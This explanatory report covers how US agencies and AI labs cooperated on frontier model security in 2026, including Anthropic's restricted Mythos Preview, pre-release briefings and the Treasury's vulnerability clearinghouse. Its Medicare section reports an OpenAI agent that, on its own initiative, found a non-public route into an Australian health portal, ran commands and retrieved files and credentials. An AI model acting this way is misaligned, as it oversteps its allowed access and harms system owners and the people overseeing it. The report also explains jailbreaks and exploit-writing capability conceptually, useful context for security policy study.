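# How the US Government and AI Labs Cooperate on the Security of Frontier Models

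## The companies, the agencies and what they have to protect

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can hold a conversation, write computer programs and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, known as labs, train such models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since April 2026, the US Treasury and several other federal agencies have dealt directly with the labs about the security of their newest models, including when a lab may release a model, which organisations may use it first, and how to protect it from theft. Most of this cooperation is voluntary, at least formally.

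### Weights, code and safeguards

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, often many billions, until the model's outputs are useful. These numbers are the model weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, 2023), defined a weight as a "numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". Training is very expensive, but the resulting weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files and has suitable hardware and software can run the model.

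Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. A lab trains and runs its models with its own source code. A thief who took only that code would learn a good deal about the lab's methods but would not get a finished model. Banks, web browsers and operating systems also run on source code, and a model can search that code for mistakes.

Labs add safeguards to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Some are trained into the model's weights, so that the model itself refuses. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that check the model's inputs and outputs and block those that look harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for attack code presented as a classroom exercise.

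Most customers never have access to a model's weights. They send text to the lab's service, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and receive text back. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a restricted model named Claude Mythos Preview, lists four such routes: Anthropic's own interface and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A lab that sells access this way can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or close an account. It can also cut off every customer, as Anthropic did with its two newest models late on 12 June 2026 after a government order, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. A lab has none of these controls over stolen weights. The thief can run them on private machines without the lab's classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

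### Why release became a security question

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a software vulnerability as a "security flaw, glitch, or weakness found in software code" that an attacker could exploit. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is the code change that removes the flaw.

The research group Epoch AI stresses in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. A programmer might notice a line of code that could let an outsider corrupt a computer's memory. Finding the exact input that crashes the program takes further work, and finding one that lets the outsider run commands on the machine usually takes even more.

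An example from Anthropic's security researchers shows how close the attacker's work is to the defender's. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver reports which numbered stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. It also decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign, which works only while the numbers are within 2³¹ of each other. An attacker could therefore report a stretch that started about 2³¹ away from the real data. The subtraction overflowed, and OpenBSD calculated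 that the start was both below the gap and above the highest byte the receiver had acknowledged so far, which is impossible in a genuine report. The system then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

A programmer who understands this flaw can add the missing check, but an attacker can use the same knowledge to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers a connection. The patch also helps both sides, since it repairs the machines whose owners install it and shows attackers where to look on the others. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for both zero-days, which are flaws that nobody had previously discovered, and N-days, which are public but not yet widely patched.

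Mythos Preview improved most over earlier models at writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching, so a lab would find it hard to build a model that can patch flaws but not exploit them.

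Anthropic has an interest in describing its product as formidable, so outside checks matter here. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview some seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found an improvement over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks with many stages. The evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026. But by then Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to finding such flaws, and older models might have found many of them with similar funding. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited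 pieces of software in the world, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic held back a general release. Instead, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could search their own systems for flaws before anyone with a comparable model attacked them. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations.

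The argument for this head start is that attackers could otherwise have the advantage for a while. Carlini and colleagues think this could happen if labs release such models carelessly, though they expect defenders to benefit more in the long run because they can fix mistakes before the software ships. The head start only helps if maintainers patch vulnerabilities during it, and patching is slow. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found. Governments understandably took an interest, since a private company was meanwhile deciding which banks and software makers could protect themselves first, and one theft of the weights would have made that decision pointless.

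### The agencies and their ordinary powers

The federal bodies involved have quite different jobs, and few of them can give a lab an order.

The Treasury protects financial stability and administers sanctions, which bar Americans from dealing with named people, firms and governments. It is also the agency responsible for the financial sector's security. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024), it does this work by persuasion, with an office of about 30 people that shares warnings with banks, coordinates with their regulators and recommends measures. The Treasury has a stronger power as chair of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American businesses. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (October 2024) told that committee to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access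 to proprietary AI training techniques.

The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and, by its description, protects national security systems and the defence industry from intrusion. It does not regulate private companies. It deals with them partly through its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, formerly the AI Security Center. According to the center's page, its remit includes protecting training data and models from attack and theft.

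The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding *Cybersecurity Directives*, but only to civilian federal agencies. One of these, *BOD 22-01*, requires those agencies to fix flaws that attackers are already using, by deadlines CISA sets. CISA also leads voluntary partnerships with private operators of critical infrastructure in 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*.

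The Commerce Department has the strongest tool, export controls, which let it restrict the transfer of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used two of its models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented because it applied technology-transfer laws to merely using a model. The department that can restrict a lab's sales also tests its models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within NIST that works by agreement with the labs and cannot block a release.

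The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity policy. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the director coordinates other agencies and reviews their budgets, but those agencies keep their own authority. DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, noted that the post has no independent legal authority, so its influence depends heavily on the president.

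Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave each of these bodies a role in testing models or coordinating fixes for software flaws, but there has been disagreement over which of them should lead.

### What came before 2026

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to a White House announcement that month. The companies' commitments included testing their models before release and protecting unreleased weights. No agency had the power to enforce them. The commitments are still public on an archived page, but Executive Order 14409 does not mention them.

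Executive Order 14110 went further. It invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report to the government on a continuing basis. They were to disclose:

- their training activities and plans, with the security around them;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them;
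- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. Safeguards did not exempt a model, because the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered models with dangerous abilities even if users received them with protections in place. This makes sense if the worry is that someone will jailbreak or steal the model.

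President Trump rescinded the order, including its reporting requirements, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that Executive Order 14409 includes some of the rescinded order's tasks. The newer order classifies models by their tested cyber capabilities instead of starting from the amount of computing used to train them, and it makes developers' participation voluntary rather than mandatory.

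Voluntary testing is the arrangement with the least legal force, but it has lasted best. In August 2024, according to MeriTalk, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The White House memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing. The institute, now called CAISI, has kept that role under the Trump administration, which renegotiated the agreements to fit its own priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

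Labs often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other frontier companies. The 2026 additions bring in some of those companies.

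### Main events since April 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected partners.
- **5 May:** NIST announces CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- **2 June:** Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations.
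- **5 June:** President Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI for national security.
- **9 June:** Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- **10 June:** CISA issues a directive on patching by risk, the subject of *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).
- **12 June:** Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's order.
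- **2 July:** Deadline under Executive Order 14409 for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws.
- **1 August:** Deadline under the same order for a voluntary framework on early government access to models.
- **August:** The government finalises that framework without publishing it.
- **29 September:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.
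- **6 October:** Anthropic moves Project Glasswing's members into a new programme with three levels of access.

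## What labs tell officials before a release

A briefing is a meeting, call or letter in which a lab tells officials about a model or a plan to release it. The lab does not hand over the model or ask for permission. Officials decide what to do with the information.

Other kinds of contact give officials more than that. In a consultation, the lab describes a plan it can still change, and officials may object, although the lab makes the final decision. In testing, government staff use the model themselves. Executive Order 14409 provides for testing, and according to SecurityWeek, it lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before public release if the developer agrees. Approval gives officials the most power, because they can refuse. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order effectively required Anthropic to get the department's approval before letting foreign nationals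 use two of its models.

The timing of a briefing often determines whether it is also a consultation. Officials who learn of a lab's plans a month ahead can object even if nobody has asked for their opinion, while a call on the morning of the launch leaves them able only to prepare for the consequences.

### The briefings on Claude Mythos Preview

News of Mythos Preview first got out by accident about two weeks before the launch, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic warned of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks, so private companies were trying it at around the time of the leak.

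Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it had briefed senior US officials on what the model could do for attackers and defenders. It named CISA, the cyberdefence agency, and CAISI, the government's centre for testing models. Anthropic had also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not tell whether anyone had accepted.

Other reports mostly agree. In Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), a company official listed CISA and NIST among those briefed. A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) listed CISA and the Commerce Department. The lists are consistent because CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Claims Journal's version of a Reuters story, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), cites a source who said Anthropic had approached the officials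 on its own initiative and had also briefed important companies. Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's policy work, then publicly confirmed the briefings, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

The briefings almost certainly took place, but it is much less clear what officials heard and when. Most of these accounts come from Anthropic, which named agencies but gave no dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had a real chance to object.

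CISA's experience shows that a briefing alone does little for an agency that needs to act. Axios found that two weeks after the launch, CISA still could not use Mythos Preview, although CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the National Security Agency was using it. The industries CISA helps protect were deeply worried about AI-powered attacks. The agency had also lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

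CISA got full access to the model only around June, according to Defense One (2026), and even then the Office of the National Cyber Director had not set clear rules for using it. So for about two months, CISA had the developer's description of the model but no way to check it.

### Who decided to limit the release

Anthropic presented the limited release as its own decision. It wrote in the announcement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that models of this class needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs before general release. It planned to test those safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model. More than 50 organisations received Mythos Preview. News reports usually put the number at about 40, which leaves out the eleven launch partners.

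Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, gave a different version on Fox News on 10 April. He said the administration's steps included "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" until officials had "figured everything out", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). If he was right, Anthropic and officials at least consulted each other, and officials may have had something close to approval power over when a wider release could go ahead.

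The evidence fits Anthropic's version better. The company's partners had been using the model for weeks before Hassett spoke, so it had already chosen a restricted release and picked the first users. The condition it gave for a wider release was better safeguards, not clearance from officials. CAISI had no power to block a release, and the Commerce Department did not try to use export controls to block one until June.

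Hassett may still have been referring to a real promise. A company that had already decided to hold back could easily have promised officials that it would, and an official could honestly call that an agreement. Only a record of the conversations could show whether this happened.

### The bank meeting of 7 April

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg named the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. They were called at short notice, but many were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

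Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not come. JPMorgan was the only bank among the launch partners Anthropic had named. Judging by that list, the bankers in the room did not have access to the model they were hearing about, although their competitor did.

People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions to defend their systems. This request was very general, and neither Bloomberg nor Reuters mentioned a deadline, a list of flaws to fix or an offer of access, although the Treasury later worked with the largest banks on patching.

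Anthropic's published examples would not have given the banks much more to act on. None was specifically about a financial institution. The closest was a browser attack in which a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

The request mattered mainly because of who made it. The Fed sends examiners into banks, and regulators already make banks hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational failures. Regulators also class every bank at the meeting as systemically important, meaning its failure could damage the wider financial system. A bank that ignored the warning would have had to explain itself at its next examination, whereas officials had no comparable power over Anthropic.

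Some of Bloomberg's sources thought that the presence of Powell, the Fed chair, also made the warning look less like part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court.

The meeting probably grew out of Anthropic's briefings. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo, calls it "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". The shared date supports this, but "undoubtedly" is too strong. Hassett confirmed the meeting and said that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks", but he did not say how the two had learned of those risks.

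People learned about Mythos Preview at different times and in different detail. Private partners had the model itself for several weeks. Some senior officials got a description of it at an unknown date before the launch. Most of the bank chiefs heard about it from those officials on the day the announcement was published. Foreign financial authorities reacted later. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met the country's large lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting with banks and insurers.

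### Contact after the launch

Axios reported on 14 April that the administration had also held calls with the heads of technology and security companies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led the administration's response. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, was sceptical of such meetings, telling Axios that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time." He wanted staff who would turn the tasks from each meeting into policy and ask the operators of water plants or phone networks what would work in practice. CISA and NIST would normally do this, but the administration had spent the previous year cutting CISA.

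Contact then moved to the top of the government. Fortune (2026) reported on 17 April that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei spoke to both Wiles and Bessent, according to AI Magazine's *Inside Anthropic CEO's Mythos Talk with the White House*, and the White House said afterwards that they had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" for the challenges of scaling the technology. This sounds more like a consultation than a briefing, since both sides have to accept a protocol. But the White House did not say in its statement what the protocols were or whether anyone had agreed to them.

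The officials who heard Anthropic's warnings were also potential customers. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks on using Mythos inside the federal government, and the Treasury was among the agencies that wanted it.

In a CNBC interview on 14 May, Bessent described a wider arrangement in which the government was consulting with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and he called the companies "very good partners" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also expected "step function" gains, meaning sudden jumps in ability, from Google's and OpenAI's models.

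The interview is good evidence that officials were in touch with all three labs, but weaker evidence of consultation in the strict sense, because Bessent did not say whether officials could object to a release or had ever done so. His forecast might mean that Google and OpenAI had told officials about unreleased models, but he could also have based it on public information. Clark had said in April that Mythos was ahead of the curve but not a "special model", which implied that rivals would catch up.

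### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

The government had finalised its August framework for early access by the time Google was ready to release its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, so officials no longer had to rely on a briefing. On 30 September, Google released the model only to members of its Fairwind Program, a group of vetted security defenders. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders first*, put the membership at more than 650 organisations, over ten times the number that had access to Mythos Preview at its launch. Members received a version without the usual safeguards on cyber tasks.

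Officials knew about Argon. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, and Riley both reported that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release process. Riley described it as a process for giving access to models, so it includes testing, not just a briefing.

There is no good evidence that Google consulted officials about its release plan. Google gave its own reasons for limiting the release. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, wrote that capabilities at this level required "a phased approach", and the company said it was still strengthening its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons development. Neither report mentions an official who asked for the limits or had a say in when they would end.

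Argon's limited release began on 30 September. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. So officials either received Argon before 30 September or had less than two weeks with it before the general public did, although the June order allowed for up to a month of vetting.

How early officials needed the model depends on what "pre-release" means. If a release begins when the first outside user gets access, officials needed the model before the 650 organisations got it. If it begins when the general public gets access, officials could have received the model on the same day as those organisations, or later.

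### The Medicare portal

The second hard case did not involve a release. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by browsing websites and running commands.

OpenAI had told the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI later said that the model had trouble finding the figures and took actions the company had not authorised (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The model found a non-public way into the service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files.

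The harm seems to have been small. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregate statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Some experts doubt that the incident was a hack at all. The news site The Record looked at archived versions of the portal and found that the portal's own code sent some queries through a guest entrance that needed no password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

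What angered the government was the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team documents the incident. It was reviewing old training runs because its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
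- **11 September:** Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the flaw is real.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office hears of the incident.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident a few days later and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026; Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took about four weeks to send a notice after documenting the incident, and the government then took nine days to pass the notice to the prime minister's office.

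Briefing officials before releases would not have helped, because the model was an experimental one for internal use that OpenAI did not intend to release. Such briefings also go to security officials in the lab's own country, but an incident notice has to reach whoever runs the affected system, in this case an agency on the other side of the world.

Marles said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the incident when they met earlier in September, according to the Guardian's reporting as relayed by Bot Mutiny. It is not known whether Altman knew of it by then, but OpenAI's security team had documented it weeks before.

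OpenAI said that its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its thresholds for disclosing incidents, but its statement did not explain what those thresholds were. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, OpenAI told the institute on 24 September, two weeks after it told Services Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it "should have handled our response better". It also promised a taskforce of outside Australian experts, who are due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026.

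### Arguments over informal briefings

One argument for informal briefings is that they can be fast. Anthropic needed no statute, form or designated office to warn officials about Mythos Preview, and the largest banks had their own warning by the day of the launch. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said it had waited until it could send the agencies a full report, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings. A phone call in August would have been more useful, though less thorough. But informality doesn't guarantee speed, since OpenAI could have called at any time and did not.

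Labs' candour is harder to assess. A lab may admit more about a model's dangers in a private conversation than in a formal filing that a regulator or an opponent in court could use against it. Anthropic briefed the government while it was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which suggests that informal contact can continue even when the relationship is bad. Only the participants know whether Anthropic was franker in private than in its public statements, which were already alarming.

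Some secrecy was necessary, because nearly all the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched in April and describing them publicly would have helped attackers. But officials can learn that a model writes working exploits without seeing any unpatched flaws, and Anthropic published that much itself. Keeping those flaws secret also does not require hiding who met whom or what the lab promised.

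The main objection is that officials depend on the lab's account. In its 10 September email, which is among the Australian documents, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. Less than three weeks later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. The company may have learned more in between, and early notices often need correcting. Still, an agency that relied on the email might have left stolen credentials in use.

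Outside testing can check a lab's claims about a new model, and tests of Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's central claim that the model was unusually good at attacks. But the tests took time, and Bessent and Powell warned the banks before any of the results were public. They were right to do so, because waiting for confirmation would have done more harm than a false alarm, and the banks only had to take precautions they needed anyway. Relying on a lab's word in this way would be harder to defend if officials were deciding to ban a model or to favour one company's product.

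Private briefings also leave people out. OpenAI was not a Glasswing partner, although Google, another direct competitor, was and could use Mythos Preview. Axios reported that firms specialising in securing critical infrastructure seemed to have little presence in the first rollout. Canadian and British authorities met their banks only after the news was public, although those banks use many of the same operating systems and browsers.

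Anthropic later reduced the problem by relaxing its confidentiality rules. Glasswing's members could then share their findings with regulators, other companies' security teams and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. This helped outsiders defend themselves, but it did not reveal what Anthropic had told officials.

The lack of a public record is the most serious weakness and the easiest to fix. Australians can follow the Medicare notice almost hour by hour because OpenAI put it in writing and the government released the correspondence after a senator requested it. Nobody can follow the Mythos briefings this way, so Hassett's claim about an agreement remains hard to check.

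A record does not have to be public immediately. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short strings of characters computed from a document, for flaws it could not yet describe. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but anyone who later receives the text can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A lab could likewise publish hashes of its briefing notes, then release the notes once the flaws were patched.

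## The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws and the dispute over who leads

Warning people that a model can break into their software does little good unless someone fixes the flaws. In June 2026, President Trump told the Treasury to organise this work through a clearinghouse, a central body that collects reports of software flaws, checks them and helps get them fixed. The government calls it Gold Eagle.

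### Why a finance ministry

The Treasury was already responsible for the financial sector's security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sought a more active role in AI policy after banks warned that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems open to attack, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*.

Banks use one of these systems, Fedwire, to send each other money instantly. In the first quarter of 2026 it carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, an average of about $5 million each. The Treasury also uses it to move its own money. Private alternatives exist but cannot handle every transaction, so if Fedwire went down, solvent banks and companies might be unable to pay what they owed.

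Mueller mentions no flaw in Fedwire, and the worry is older than Mythos. Banks, the Treasury and the Fed had spent years working on other ways to move money during an outage. Some of the warnings also suited the banks, which argued that the danger grows as more nonbanks, often their competitors, use the Fed's systems. Still, an outage would be so costly that Bessent didn't need proof of a flaw to take the warnings seriously.

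The Treasury had worked with industry on a different AI security problem before. In February 2026 it began releasing six resources on AI in finance, developed with industry and regulators. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* lists governance, data practices, transparency, fraud and digital identity among the subjects, and small and mid-sized institutions as the main beneficiaries. This work gave the Treasury useful contacts but little practice at confirming flaws in other organizations' software or persuading the owners to fix them.

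CISA, the cyberdefence agency, had been discussing something like a clearinghouse. In 2025 the White House ordered a centre for sharing information about AI security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, knew of no completion date for the centre, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, thought the Treasury's clearinghouse mirrored the plan for the centre.

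### The order and the machinery behind it

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Its tasks are coordinating scans across organisations to avoid duplication, finding and confirming flaws, deciding which repairs come first, and distributing patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to take part.

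The order provided no new money. The White House (2026) said in its launch announcement that open-source groups and infrastructure companies had built the system using the government's existing authorities and resources. The launch came in mid-July, nearly two weeks after the deadline. But officials described the clearinghouse as already working, so the Treasury may have met the deadline.

Reports arrive through VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute also operates the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts mediate between people who find flaws and the owners of the software. CISA already used VINCE for ordinary reports, and Gold Eagle works inside it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. So the Treasury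 manages the clearinghouse, but CISA and the institute do much of the technical work.

### One flaw from scan to patch

The government has published little about the procedure, so parts of the following invented example are guesswork.

Suppose a large bank wants to scan its payment software with a restricted model. The software uses an open-source library, code that anyone may read and reuse, to read incoming payment messages. Each message includes a reference field and a number giving that field's length. The library reserves room for 140 characters but copies as many as that number specifies. A 5,000-character field would therefore overwrite neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker might use this to run commands on the bank's server.

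The bank starts by telling the clearinghouse which version of the library it plans to scan, so that a second bank or a federal agency can scan something else. The bank shares no source code at this point, although a list of the software it uses would already help an attacker. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and specializes in reporting flaws, doubts that this step will achieve much. She told Cybersecurity Dive that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent", while researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). She thinks the clearinghouse could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

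Next, the model reads the library's source code and flags the careless copying. The government also plans to run such searches itself with closed models, including Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Models raise false alarms, as curl's maintainers found, so someone has to build an oversized message and check that it crashes the library. The clearinghouse also has to check whether the flaw has already been reported. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies had become much better at weeding out false reports themselves, so having the clearinghouse check reports may be less valuable than it seemed in the spring.

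Engineers then decide how urgent the repair is. A senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described a joint team from industry and government. For the payment library, the team would want to know how many organisations use it, whether outsiders can send it messages directly, and whether anyone has written an exploit. The government might also know from intelligence that a foreign group is targeting payment companies. A volunteer who maintains the library could not find that out alone, and experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive thought such advice was among the most useful things the clearinghouse could offer.

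Finally, the maintainers add the missing length check and the clearinghouse tells the library's users to install the new version. Attackers can read the public fix too, so users need to hear about it quickly. In March, the security firm Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. A bank that can't restart its payment server immediately could block overlong messages until the weekend. When Gold Eagle launched, officials were still building the system for sending out details of flaws without leaking them.

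### Who has to see the source code

Nobody had to share private source code in this example, because the library was public. If the bank had written the faulty code itself, the first outsider to receive it would probably be the lab or the cloud company hosting the model, because the bank doesn't have the weights it would need to run the model itself.

The bank might not have to send the code to the government. Its engineers could confirm the flaw and report only a description. To verify the flaw independently, CERT/CC would need the source code or a working copy of the program. But if no other organisation uses the program, the bank can repair it with little need for the clearinghouse.

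When the bank buys software from a supplier, it usually gets only the finished program, and the supplier keeps the source code. The bank or CERT/CC can send the supplier a test message that triggers the crash, so the supplier's programmers can find the mistake on their own machines.

A description of an unpatched flaw can be more dangerous to share than the source code, because it shows an attacker exactly where to look. CERT/CC staff, government staff and the industry engineers who help with triage may see it, and some of those engineers could work for a competitor. Section 3 of the White House order requires confidentiality, intellectual-property protection and limits on disclosure for labs that give the government access to their models, but section 2(d) contains no such terms for companies that report flaws.

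Companies therefore depend on other law, mainly the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that the act limits companies' liability for sharing information about cyber threats and offers confidentiality and some protection from regulators. But the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The senior official who spoke to The Record said the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Wiley Rein suggested contracts between participants and the government as a fallback.

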